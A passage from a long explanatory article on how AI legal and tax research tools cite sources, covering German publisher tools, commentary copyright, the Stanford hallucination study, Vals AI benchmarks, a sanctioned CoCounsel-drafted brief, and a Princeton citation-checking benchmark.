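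Haufe, another publisher, lets software companies build its AI assistant, CoPilot, into their own products. Haufe warns them in its *Usage Guidelines* that it can no longer guarantee accuracy if they summarize or reformulate CoPilot's answers. The same must be true when CoPilot itself summarizes Haufe's commentaries.

### What the other tools show

In January 2026, the German association of tax advisers (DStV) compared eleven AI tools in *Digitale Transformation in der Steuerberatung*. The comparison relies on questionnaires that the vendors filled in, and it does not rank the tools. Some details were wrong or are now out of date. For example, it lists Otto Schmidt's Answers as having no trial period, but Otto Schmidt offers four free weeks.

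For checking, the main difference between the tools is how much of the source they put in front of the adviser.

| Tool | What the adviser gets besides the answer |
|---|---|
| Otto Schmidt Answers | Footnotes in the answer, linked to the documents |
| Beck-Noxtua | Numbers after the statements, which open a card with the source excerpt and a link to the full text |
| Haufe CoPilot Tax | A list of links at the end of the answer |
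| NWB KIRA | A choice of sources before the AI writes the answer |
| Frag den Schmidt | Source references in two versions, the original and a longer one by AI |

Beck-Noxtua makes a first check easiest because it shows the source passage beside the sentence it is meant to support. According to Noxtua, one more click opens the full commentary, judgment or article in C.H.Beck's database, beck-online. Opening the full text matters because the next paragraph may contain an exception.

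According to Haufe, CoPilot Tax puts the links to the original documents at the end of each answer, so the adviser has to work out which link belongs to which sentence. Haufe's *Copilot Usage* says the company plans to add footnotes within the text to the version it offers to software companies, but gives no date.

NWB KIRA involves the adviser earlier. A 2024 test version listed ten sources and let the user exclude some before the AI wrote anything. At that point, an adviser could remove a 2019 article with the 35-euro limit or notice that the 2017 judgment was missing. The list doesn't help with errors the model makes while writing.

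Frag den Schmidt ("ask the Schmidt") searches only the Schmidt commentary. The book is dense and full of abbreviations, so advisers may welcome the longer AI version of a passage. But that version rephrases the original, so an adviser who compares an AI answer only with it has not yet checked the answer against the commentary itself.

Commentaries would suit deterministic quoting, in which ordinary software inserts the stored text, because their paragraphs are already numbered and their publishers own the text or have licensed it. The publishers could put the exact paragraph at the top of each answer and let the model write only the part about the client.

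### A test with three questions

In *KI-Tools mit Verlagsinhalten im TAXPUNK Praxistest*, Hoppe and Groß tried out five tools in 2024: Answers, CoPilot Tax, the NWB test version, a DATEV prototype and Deubner Tax KI. This comes closest to an independent test of these products, but Deubner, whose tool was tested, hosts the report on its website, and the testers promote their own chatbot in it.

Each tool received three questions. The first was how Germany taxes the private use of a company car. The second was what the taxable amount is for a petrol or diesel car with a list price of 50,000 euros and a commute of 15 kilometers. Under the usual flat-rate method, the monthly amount is 1% of the list price plus 0.03% for each kilometer of the commute, or 500 + 225 = 725 euros. The third was whether a company that converts a digital record must also keep the original file.

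All five tools answered all three questions correctly. But these are standard questions, and the second has an answer key. Hoppe and Groß say they didn't test complex individual cases, where they expected the tools to reach their limits. They also found that some tools gave different answers when asked the same question again, which is a problem for an adviser who wants to show later how an answer came about.

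In an extra round, the testers asked ChatGPT what a company has to keep when it receives an invoice as a PDF attached to an email. ChatGPT overlooked a rule that the company need not keep an email that merely delivered the invoice. The testers then had Answers and Deubner Tax KI review the flawed answer, and both corrected it. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one error, which the testers already knew about.

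All of these tools have changed since 2024, and their language models have improved a great deal, so the test is weak evidence of how well or badly they perform now. DStV recommends that firms start with a trial run on real research cases, which would at least include the kind of question that Hoppe and Groß left out.

### The champagne, quoted and rephrased

Suppose the company with the 45-euro bottle puts its question to two tools, and both find the same commentary paragraph. The first tool quotes it. This paragraph is made up, but the rule in it is real:

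> "Gifts to anyone other than an employee are deductible only if everything the recipient received in the financial year cost no more than 50 euros in total. Above that, the giver loses the whole deduction. Flat-rate tax paid by the giver counts towards the limit (Bundesfinanzhof 2017; a.A. the tax offices)."

The second tool rephrases it and puts a link after each sentence:

> "Your company can deduct the champagne because the bottle cost 45 euros and the annual allowance for client gifts is 50 euros. Paying flat-rate tax on the gift does not affect this."

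The second answer is easier to read and gives the company what it asked for. It also turns the limit into an allowance, presents the tax offices' practice as settled law and assumes that the client received nothing else. Each link leads to a genuine paragraph that would have prevented these mistakes. The adviser's work differs as follows:

| Check | After the quoted paragraph | After the rephrased answer |
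|---|---|---|
| Does the wording match the commentary? | No check needed if software inserted the text | Compare each claim with the linked paragraph |
| Is the paragraph up to date? | Compare it with the current statute | Open the link, then do the same |
| What else did the client receive? | The paragraph prompts the question | The adviser has to think of it |
| Can the company reclaim VAT? | The adviser has to think of it | The adviser has to think of it |
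| Does the flat tax count? | Choose between the court and the tax offices | Discover the dispute first, then choose |
| Is there another condition elsewhere? | Read on in the commentary | Read on in the commentary |

The last check matters here because both answers omit a requirement. Under section 4(7) of the Income Tax Act, a company can deduct such gifts only if it records them individually and separately from its other expenses. An adviser might come across this rule by leafing through the commentary, but not by reading only the linked paragraph.

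An adviser who gets the quoted paragraph still has to apply the law, while the rephrased answer already applies it using unstated assumptions. The rephrased answer saves time mostly when the adviser skips some of the checks in the table. An adviser who does all of them saves little time, and the Stanford experiment suggests that comparing the wording may take longer.

### What a commentary can't settle

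An accurate quotation from a commentary can still misstate current law if the commentary is out of date, and printed editions age quickly in tax law. Kirchhof's *Einkommensteuergesetz* (2020) covers the rules for the 2019 tax year and for advice in 2020, when the gift limit was 35 euros. The 2023 edition of the Schmidt also predates the March 2024 act that raised the limit.

Online commentaries are not necessarily current. In a contract with the Bremen justice system, C.H.Beck (2018) stated that it generally did not update commentaries in beck-online between print editions, unless they were designed as online works. Otto Schmidt says that its authors update their online commentaries continuously. That helps with current questions, but a tax audit may take place years later, when the paragraph the adviser relied on may read differently. Answers keeps a history of questions and answers, and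 the adviser would do well to save the paragraph too.

A commentary may also represent one side of a dispute, and a publisher's database may contain only some of the commentators. Haufe offers two income-tax commentaries in one package and advertises this as double legal certainty, but the Schmidt commentary is not one of them. Schweitzer Online, a bookseller, describes an Otto Schmidt civil-law package in which the AI tool Answers refers to the package's own sources. If such a tool reports the "prevailing opinion", the adviser should check which commentators its database includes.

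Finally, a commentary has no legal force. In the ticket case, the Bundesfinanzhof rejected the view of some commentators. A company that had followed them would have had a respectable argument but would still have lost.

US tax penalty rules explicitly exclude treatises from the authorities that can support a taxpayer's position. A taxpayer who substantially understates the income tax due normally owes a penalty of 20% of the underpayment. The penalty does not apply to a position for which there was "substantial authority", meaning that the authorities in its favor carry substantial weight compared with those against it. Treasury Regulation 1.6662-4(d)(3)(iii) lists what counts as authority, including statutes, regulations, court cases, revenue rulings, tax treaties and congressional committee reports. Under the same regulation, conclusions in treatises, legal periodicals and the opinions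 of tax professionals "are not authority".

The regulation adds that the authorities underlying such a conclusion may count. An adviser can therefore use a treatise to find cases and then rely on them. But an AI answer that quotes the treatise word for word, names its author and links to the right page contributes nothing to substantial authority until somebody reads the cases in the footnotes. The rule concerns one kind of penalty, and a taxpayer who relied on professional advice in good faith may have a separate defense. US courts also cite treatises they find persuasive.

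American publishers still consider commentary essential for AI tools. Wolters Kluwer's *Trust without trade-offs* (2026) argues that statutes and cases leave gaps, and that a tool built on them alone leaves the interpretation to the model. The company sells such commentary, so it has an interest in saying this, but the argument is plausible because a model given an expert's account of how two rules fit together is less likely to combine them wrongly. The adviser still needs the statute or the case to defend the answer.

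### Who may quote a commentary

Under section 5 of the German Copyright Act, anyone may copy statutes, judgments and the headnotes that courts write for them, but a commentary belongs to its author or publisher. An adviser may quote a paragraph of a commentary to support an argument in a letter to the tax office, but a company that displayed whole paragraphs as its answers to thousands of customers would almost certainly need a licence.

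The law also allows software to analyze texts to which its operator has lawful access, unless the owner reserves that right, as publishers do. C.H.Beck prohibits use of Arconada Valbuena's article with AI systems in a notice at the top of the article, and Erich Schmidt Verlag reserves the right to text and data mining on the copyright page of Apitz's *Ertragsteuerrecht* (2026).

As a result, the publishers mostly build these tools themselves or with a partner, using their own books. There are exceptions, such as Haufe, whose database also includes commentaries from Otto Schmidt and Schäffer-Poeschel. An outside developer without a licence has a reason to paraphrase commentaries rather than quote them, because copyright protects an author's wording and not the legal rule it describes. A paraphrase is therefore much less likely to infringe than a copied paragraph, but it is also harder to check.

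Licences can prevent users from checking whether a cited source supports the answer. Noxtua says that users can open a cited source only if their beck-online subscription covers it. According to Otto Schmidt, members of a test club for Answers see the names of the sources but can't open them.

In the United States, too, the law itself is free to copy. In *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020), the Supreme Court extended this to the annotations in Georgia's official code, because they were the work of the legislature. Editorial text by private publishers remains protected, and the leading dispute about its use in AI is *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*.

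Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. Ross, a startup, wanted to train an AI search engine for judgments, but Thomson Reuters refused to license its content. Ross then bought about 25,000 sets of legal questions and answers from another company, which had used Westlaw's headnotes to write them. The finished search engine showed users judgments but no headnotes.

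In February 2025 a federal judge in Delaware, Stephanos Bibas, ruled that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. He reasoned that even a headnote copied word for word from a judgment can be original, because the editor chose which words to take, as a sculptor chooses what to cut from a block of marble. He also rejected Ross's fair use defense, mainly because Ross had set out to compete with Westlaw. Bibas noted that Ross's system was not generative AI, so the ruling doesn't directly decide what a tool that writes answers may do.

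The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit agreed in June 2025 to review both originality and fair use before any trial, and it heard arguments that December. Originality would hardly be in question for a German commentary, which contains far more of its author's own reasoning than a headnote does.

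## Legal research tools graded by hand: the Stanford study

Otto Schmidt gives no error rate for Answers, and in early 2024 LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, gave none for their AI tools either. The two companies have long dominated legal research in the United States, and both had just added these tools to their databases. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive said that RAG reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". Six researchers from Stanford and Yale tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani et al., 2025). They had no automated test to run, so they wrote questions whose answers they could establish themselves and graded every response by hand.

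### Writing the questions

The researchers compiled 202 questions. They copied 20 from a bar exam course and 20 from LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks for AI, and wrote or adapted the other 162.

| Kind of question | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | What are the four fair use factors? |
| Specific to a court or a time | 70 | Does the Eighth Circuit let private parties bring suits under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act? |
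| False premise | 22 | Which case shows that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels? |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in a particular case? |

For most of these, graders could check answers against the exam publisher's answer key, Bloomberg Law's articles on questions that divide the federal appeals courts, or the local rules on courts' websites. They relied on their own knowledge only for some definitions of legal doctrines.

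On 22 March 2024 the team preregistered the questions by depositing them in a public registry before running the test. This kept the researchers from swapping questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong. They later reworded a few for clarity. Excluding those lowers the legal tools' hallucination rates by one or two percentage points.

### Correct answers and grounded answers

Each response could get two grades. The first was for correctness: a response was incorrect if it contained any false statement, even an unimportant one. Correct responses then got a grade for groundedness, which is about whether the cited sources support the answer. The researchers illustrate the grades with the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage:

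| Response | Grade | Counted as |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Correct and grounded | Accurate |
| Yes, with no source | Correct but ungrounded | Incomplete |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Correct but misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| No | Incorrect | Hallucinated |
| A refusal to answer | Refusal | Incomplete |

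In this study, a hallucination is either a false statement or a false claim that a source supports a statement. LexisNexis used the word more narrowly and promised only that its links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that, by that standard, a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would be free of hallucinations.

The scheme was strict about false statements, but a response that omitted something relevant still counted as correct. The short answer about the champagne, which cites section 4(5) but leaves out the client's other gifts, would probably have counted as accurate. The study's accuracy figures therefore mostly measure false statements.

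Three people did the first round of grading. A fourth, who had seen only the written instructions, graded 48 of the responses again and gave the same final label to 85.4% of them, or 41. Some of that agreement would happen by luck. Cohen's kappa is a measure that corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The team reports a kappa of 0.77, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 37% of the responses. That kappa is good for legal work, but the graders still disagreed on about one response in seven. Two graders could also agree on a wrong label because they misread a case in the same way.

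### Results from spring 2024

The researchers put the questions to Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. For comparison, they also tested OpenAI's GPT-4 without a database or web search. The percentages below come from the team's counts. The last column leaves out incomplete responses.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete responses |
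|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated no more often than Lexis+ AI, but only because it rarely gave a complete answer. It searched a collection of practice guides rather than the law itself. GPT-4 was accurate more often than Westlaw's tool, partly because that tool gave incomplete answers to 23 of the 30 factual recall questions.

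Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. The study counted a whole response as a hallucination if it contained one false sentence, so longer answers had more chances to fail, and they take lawyers more time to check.

The researchers deliberately chose hard questions and caution that their rates do not estimate how often lawyers encounter hallucinations in everyday work. They wanted to know whether RAG had eliminated hallucinations, and the results are clear enough to answer that question.

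The team could often identify the cause of an error by comparing the response with the documents the tool had fetched. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations. Faulty reasoning was the most common cause for Westlaw, contributing to 61% of its hallucinations, often after the tool had found relevant documents.

### A real case cited for the opposite of its holding

One of Westlaw's errors concerned how much a person convicted of mortgage fraud has to repay. The offender owes the lender's loss, minus the value of any part of the property that the lender has got back. Westlaw's AI cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* (2014) as establishing that a lender that receives the collateral has got back part of the loan money. The Court held the opposite. The property is the money the bank lent, so receiving the house that secured the loan doesn't count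 as getting part of it back.

For example, a bank might lend $200,000 against a house, take the house when it is worth $150,000 and later sell it for $120,000. Under *Robers*, the borrower owes $80,000 because only the money from the sale counts. If the house itself counted as returned property, the borrower would owe $50,000.

*Robers* is a real Supreme Court decision on exactly this question, and it is still good law. The answer fails only the last of Taranukhin and Shwartz's five conditions for legal warrant, which is that the source supports the claim. Looking up the citation would not reveal the error. But a lawyer who opened the case would find the relevant sentence three pages in, and a tool that quoted that sentence instead of rephrasing it would show the reader the contradiction.

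A quotation would have helped less with another error. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against camping on state land as if it were in force, and cited the judgment in which the state's supreme court struck it down. The judgment describes the law, so a tool could quote that description accurately and still mislead the reader.

Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the software added citations after writing the text and left out any case that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, this safeguard against citing bad law also removed the evidence that the statement was wrong.

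### The vendors' objections and the second run

The first version of the study, a May 2024 preprint, did not include AI-Assisted Research because Thomson Reuters had refused the team access three times. The team tested Ask Practical Law AI instead. The legal technology blog LawSites reported that critics called this the wrong product because it covers only how-to guides, templates and similar material. Thomson Reuters then granted access, and the researchers ran the same questions on AI-Assisted Research in late May. The objection was fair, but AI-Assisted Research, the company's main research tool, hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

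Thomson Reuters replied that its internal tests had found a lower rate, according to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). That may well be true, since a company that tests everyday questions should get better results than researchers who pick hard ones. But outsiders can't judge the claim without seeing the company's questions and grading rules. LexisNexis also disputed the findings. When it released a second generation of Lexis+ AI later in 2024, it said it was promising linked citations free of hallucinations, not perfection.

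The study's figures are out of date. The researchers noticed Lexis+ AI's answers changing even while they were testing it. LexisNexis has since released Protégé, in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters released a new CoCounsel that August. The rates of 17% and 33% don't show how often these newer products make mistakes.

### Vals AI compares the tools with lawyers

The benchmarking company Vals AI has published two more recent evaluations. The first, from February 2025, covered tasks such as summarizing documents and answering questions about them, and included an earlier version of CoCounsel, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). The second, *VLAIR* (2025), covered legal research, using 200 questions and model answers written by a group of law firms. Three legal AI products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and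 a group of practicing lawyers answered the questions. The lawyers had two weeks and could use any research tool except generative AI.

Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them, and at least two people graded each answer. Accuracy made up half of the score, the quality of the citations 40% and presentation 10%. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers 69%. By July 2025, the specialized legal products no longer had an advantage over ChatGPT in accuracy. Counting only the questions the products answered, the legal products averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, but scored six points higher for their citations.

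Answers with errors could count toward Vals AI's 80% accuracy score. Graders could give two of three points to an answer that reached the right conclusion but contained minor factual errors. Magesh and colleagues would have called the same answer a hallucination, so comparing Vals AI's 80% with Lexis+ AI's 65% can't show how much the technology improved in between. Williams complains that studies of legal AI use methods too different to compare, and that they record how often tools fail but not how badly. Vals AI's partial credit at least separates small errors from serious ones.

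The lawyers lost many points by being brief. One question was whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofits. The lawyers gave the basic rule and one case and scored 18%, while the AI products explained the exceptions and scored 80% to 100%. On a question about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed "broker", the lawyers recognized that it was about securities and scored 100%. Some of the AI products treated it as a real estate question, and their scores ranged from 3% to 80%.

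The report also shows how expert grading can go wrong. ChatGPT did not attempt a question about campaign contribution limits and should have scored zero for accuracy, but the graders gave it half a point on average "for unknown reasons". Vals AI does not publish how often its graders agreed.

Another model answer went out of date during the study. It listed three states whose laws require hospitals to use a uniform application for financial assistance, with a note that Colorado's law would lapse on 1 July 2025. Vals AI collected the answers in the first three weeks of July, when only two of those laws were still in effect.

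The biggest weakness is that Vals AI tests a product only with the vendor's consent and lets vendors withdraw before publication. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that all the market leaders were missing from the research report. At least one major vendor took part but did not want its results published, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). At least one of the remaining participants was also a Vals AI customer. The published scores may therefore be better than those of a typical legal AI product, and they don't show whether Westlaw and Lexis have improved since 2024.

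### Law professors choose between answers

Vals AI's graders had model answers, but for many legal questions nobody can write one. The Yale law professor Sarath Sanga observes in Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* that two opposing arguments can both be good. Sanga co-wrote *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Nyarko, Salinas and colleagues, 2026), which used experts' preferences instead. Sixteen US professors of contract law wrote 40 questions of the kind students ask after class and answered one another's questions. They then saw pairs of answers, one by a colleague and one by an AI, without knowing which was which, and chose the one they would rather give to a student.

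In 2,918 comparisons, the professors preferred the AI's answer about 75% of the time. They flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as harmful, compared with 12.1% of their colleagues' answers. An answer counted as harmful if it was likely to mislead students or hinder their learning, according to Wally Boston's *The Uncomfortable Lesson of "Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers"*. Every professor preferred the AI answers overall. The professors' own answers varied widely in quality, with individual win rates against the AI ranging from 3% to 51%.

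The conditions somewhat favored the AI, because the professors had to answer briefly and usually without research, as they would in office hours. But length and style explained only part of the AI's lead. In Stanford Law School's *When AI Outperforms Law Professors*, Julian Nyarko says the AI answers were often more complete and covered more exceptions.

A preference still doesn't show that an answer is correct. One answer wins even if both are wrong, so a 75% win rate is compatible with almost any error rate. The low share of harmful answers is better evidence that serious mistakes were rare, since the professors presumably knew contract law well enough to notice them. But they were asked to choose an answer, not to open the sources, so they might have preferred a well-written answer that reversed the holding of an unfamiliar case, as Westlaw's answer did with *Robers*.

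Nyarko defends using preferences to judge legal work. He says that in another project they worked much better than scoring rubrics for high-value tasks in transactions and litigation. This is plausible when no authority contains the answer, such as when deciding which of two contract clauses serves a client better. But a reader can settle what the Supreme Court held in *Robers* by reading the opinion, no matter how many experts prefer another answer.

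### The price of expert grading

Magesh and colleagues had to grade 808 responses. They also had to paste every question into the legal tools by hand, because LexisNexis's terms prohibit automated access. At 20 minutes per response, the low end of Taranukhin and Shwartz's estimate for difficult questions, the grading would have taken about 270 hours. Vals AI's design required more work, because five participants answering 200 questions produce about 1,000 answers, and at least two graders review each one.

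Each new version of a product requires redoing most of this work. Reusing the same questions is also risky, because a published question may end up in a model's training data. The Stanford team therefore kept a random half of its dataset private.

Letting a language model do the grading can save money. Nyarko and colleagues checked an LLM judge against the professors' majority opinions and then used it to rank more AI systems. The judge made 42,652 comparisons, more than 14 times as many as the professors, according to Wally Boston. But LLM judges tend to rate longer answers and answers from related models higher, so the exact ranking is less reliable than the general result that all the AI systems beat the average professor.

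Magesh and colleagues decided against automated grading in 2024 for two reasons. Language models could not yet tell a court's holding from its passing remarks, and the cited document often did not show why an answer was wrong, for example when a later case had overruled the cited one. Better models weaken the first reason, but the second still applies to any grader, human or AI, that reads only the cited document.

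### A brief drafted with CoCounsel

Judges also end up checking AI output by hand after a lawyer has filed it. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, dealt with a brief drafted with Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel. John Farris had pleaded guilty in a drug case and was appealing against a sentencing enhancement for playing a leading role. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, had a staff member upload documents from the trial court to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft. Howe then worked on it for six hours. The judges first became suspicious because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

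They found three quotations that did not appear in the cited sources, although the sources were all real. The brief also misrepresented two earlier decisions of the same court. It claimed that in *United States v. Washington* the court had reversed an enhancement like Farris's, when the court had upheld it. The court did cancel an enhancement in *United States v. Anthony*, but for a reason irrelevant to Farris, and the defendant there had admitted to being a supervisor. Howe conceded that the AI had produced these errors and that he had not checked the draft properly. The court removed him from the case and refused to pay him for the appeal.

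The Sixth Circuit cited Magesh and colleagues to warn lawyers that even tools from trusted providers can be inaccurate. One lawyer's case can't show how often CoCounsel makes mistakes, and drafting a brief is a different task from answering research questions. But Howe's office acquired CoCounsel in August 2025, more than a year after the Stanford test, and the error about *Washington* is the same kind as the one about *Robers*.

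A program could have caught all three false quotations by searching the cited sources for the quoted text. The claim about *Washington* was harder to check because the case is real and deals with the right enhancement. A checker has to read it to learn that the court ruled the other way.

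## Software that checks legal citations: the Princeton benchmark

Howe's brief contained false quotations and misrepresented cases. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Liu, Stammbach and Henderson of Princeton University tested whether AI systems can find such errors. A system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 found the most, 84%, but more than half of its flags were false alarms. Anthropic's Claude Code raised far fewer false alarms but missed more than a third of the errors.

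Companies already sell citation checkers to lawyers. One, CiteSentinel, flags cases and statutes that might not exist, according to The Daily Record's *As AI hallucinations hit court filings* (2026). The Princeton team did not test any such products, but it published its dataset, which a court or law firm could use to test one before buying.

### How often ChatGPT invents cases

Checkers would matter less if chatbots stopped inventing cases. Liu and colleagues tested whether this is happening by giving the same 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT models. To write the requests, they collected real court filings with invented citations and worked out what request might have produced each one. In one request, a magistrate judge wants to deny a woman a waiver of court fees, and the model has to write her objection and cite relevant cases.

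The models produced more than 8,000 citations, which the team looked up in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions. A citation counted as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if its name belonged to a different case. A real case cited for a point it doesn't support did not count, so the hallucination rates are minimums.

The first version of the paper by Liu and colleagues lists the eight models as two versions of GPT-3.5, four of GPT-4o, and one each of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. About 25% of the GPT-3.5 citations were hallucinated. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o version, from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from November 2025, a statistically significant increase. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to check.

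All eight models were defaults for free ChatGPT users, and the requests came from filings where AI had already made errors. The figures are therefore weak evidence about paid legal tools or ordinary requests. They also don't show how often models newer than GPT-5.1 invent cases.

### Five kinds of error

The US case citation *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993) refers to an opinion that begins on page 762 of volume 997 of the Federal Reporter's second series. The passage the lawyer relies on is on page 767, and lawyers call that page number a pincite. Liu and colleagues read court decisions about faulty filings, sorted the errors into five types, and inserted errors of each type into real briefs.

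| Error | Example | How the team planted it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | A plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which does not exist | Replaced the reference with one to a made-up series of law reports |
| Mismatched name | A lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with the Westlaw number of *Dolberry v. Jakob* | Swapped in the name or reference of another real case |
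| Wrong page | A brief cites page 511 for a passage on page 514 | Changed the number to an earlier page of the same opinion |
| Misquote | "Falls within those carve-outs" becomes "resides within those exclusions" | Had an AI model replace one or two words with synonyms |
| Misrepresented holding | A lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about defamation that the opinion doesn't contain | Had an AI model change the rule, for example by reversing who has to prove something |

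The briefs were filed in federal appeals courts from 2012 to 2021, before ChatGPT. The team cut them into short excerpts, chose 1,000 and planted errors in half of them. It added 300 statements by older AI models about what a case had decided, checked each one in Westlaw and found only 42 correct. The resulting benchmark, called LePhantomCite, has 1,300 excerpts with 4,499 citations, about a quarter of which (1,107) are faulty.

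The researchers planted errors, which gave them an answer key that legal work normally lacks. The key still needed corrections because the software also found more than ten mistakes that the lawyers had made. One brief gave volume 216 of the Federal Reporter for a case in volume 276, according to Liu, Stammbach and Henderson's blog post about the study, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*

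Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones. The non-existent cases are probably too easy to find because they cite made-up law reports. A chatbot is more likely to invent a plausible page in a real series, in which case a failed search could also mean that the database is incomplete. The planted misquotes may be harder to find than most real ones because they change only a word or two and keep the meaning.

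### How the software checks a citation

The team's checker is an agent, which here means a language model that uses search tools over many steps. For each excerpt it works roughly like this:

1. The model lists every citation, quotation and statement of law in the excerpt and marks each one as pending.
2. It looks up the volume and page in CourtListener. If that fails, it searches for the case by name and then searches the web.
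3. When it finds the case, it downloads the opinion and searches it for a few distinctive words from the quotation.
4. To check a statement of law, it reads the relevant part of the opinion.
5. After every step it updates its list, changing an entry to "verified" or "hallucinated" or leaving it pending. Then it chooses the next step.
6. It stops when it has dealt with every entry or has taken 30 steps, and returns the faulty passages.

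The written record helps the model keep track of what it has already checked. In the team's first design, which was different, the agent lost track of its earlier verdicts when the checking took many steps. To choose a step, the model estimates which one would reduce its uncertainty most. The instructions express this as a formula from information theory, but the model makes the estimate in words, without calculating anything.

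One brief quoted two phrases from *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter* and cited them to pages 608–09 of volume 130 of the Supreme Court Reporter. The agent looked up page 608 and found nothing, because the case begins on page 599. It then looked up page 599, downloaded the opinion and confirmed both phrases. But CourtListener's copy had no page numbers, and at step 28 the agent was still searching the web for a copy that had them. It left the page number pending and correctly did not flag it.

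### What each system found

Recall is the share of real errors that a checker flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real errors. The team measured both on 390 excerpts.

| System | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 as an agent | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| GPT-5 without search tools | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as an agent | 66.9% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B as an agent | 65.0% | 28.9% |
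| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% |

Claude Code is a commercial agent with its own workflow, and the team gave it simpler instructions and access to CourtListener. The difference from GPT-5 may therefore come as much from the software around the model as from the model itself.

GPT-5 did very well on everything that doesn't depend on page numbers:

| Error | GPT-5's recall |
|---|---|
| Non-existent case | 100% |
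| Mismatched name | 100% |
| Misquote | 95.2% |
| Misrepresented holding | 83.2% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% |

These percentages imply that wrong page numbers account for about half of the errors Claude Code missed, and that its recall without them would be about 91%. Those misses matter less to lawyers, since a wrong page number is usually the least serious of the five errors. But Claude Code found only 66.4% of the misrepresented holdings, which are more likely to mislead a judge, compared with 93.5% of the non-existent cases.

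The same model can score quite differently when the setup changes. In the first version of the paper, from May 2026, GPT-5 found only 18.2% of the wrong page numbers. The current instructions explain at length how to read page markers and say that a wrong page alone makes a citation faulty. But GPT-5's precision was higher in the first version, at about 48%, calculated from the published scores.

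Thorough checking is also slow. GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, although half of the excerpts contain no more than two citations. In about 40% of excerpts, it looked up the same citation more than once. It reached the step limit in 29.5% of excerpts, which explains more than a third of its misses, so a higher limit would probably help.

### A brief with 60 citations

Suppose a brief has 60 citations and 14 of them are faulty, close to the share in the benchmark. GPT-5 would find about 12 of the 14 (14 × 0.844). Those 12 would be 40.8% of its flags, so it would raise about 29 flags, 17 of them false alarms. By the same calculation, Claude Code would find 9 errors and raise 3 false alarms.

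| | GPT-5 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 12 | 9 |
| Errors missed | 2 | 5 |
| False alarms | 17 | 3 |
| Flags to look at | 29 | 12 |

This estimate is rough because the benchmark counts flagged pieces of text, and one citation can have several, such as a quotation and a statement of law. A whole brief may also be harder to check than a short excerpt. The longest brief in the team's collection has more than 1,000 citations.

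When errors are rarer, a larger share of the flags are false alarms, because there are more sound citations to flag by mistake. If a careful lawyer's brief had only 4 faulty citations out of 60, and each system wrongly flagged the same share of sound ones as before, GPT-5 would find 3 errors and raise 21 false alarms. Claude Code would find 2 or 3 errors and again raise about 3 false alarms.

Which system is better depends on who is using it. A lawyer about to file would probably prefer GPT-5, since reviewing 29 flags is still less work than checking all 60 citations, and an invented case can lead to a fine. A court clerk screening filings might prefer Claude Code, because a false alarm could start an inquiry into an innocent lawyer. Neither list of flags replaces checking all 60 citations, since checking only the flagged ones would miss 2 to 5 errors.

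The recall figures above also depend on the benchmark's mix of errors, of which only 14% are non-existent cases. The company LawDistrict analyzed 3,609 AI errors in US court cases and found that 53% were invented cases, 26% misrepresented real ones and 20% were false quotations, according to Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026). With LawDistrict's mix, recall would be about 95% for GPT-5 and 82% for Claude Code. Those figures are probably too optimistic, because LawDistrict could count only errors that somebody had noticed, and invented cases are the easiest to notice.

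### Page numbers and missing cases

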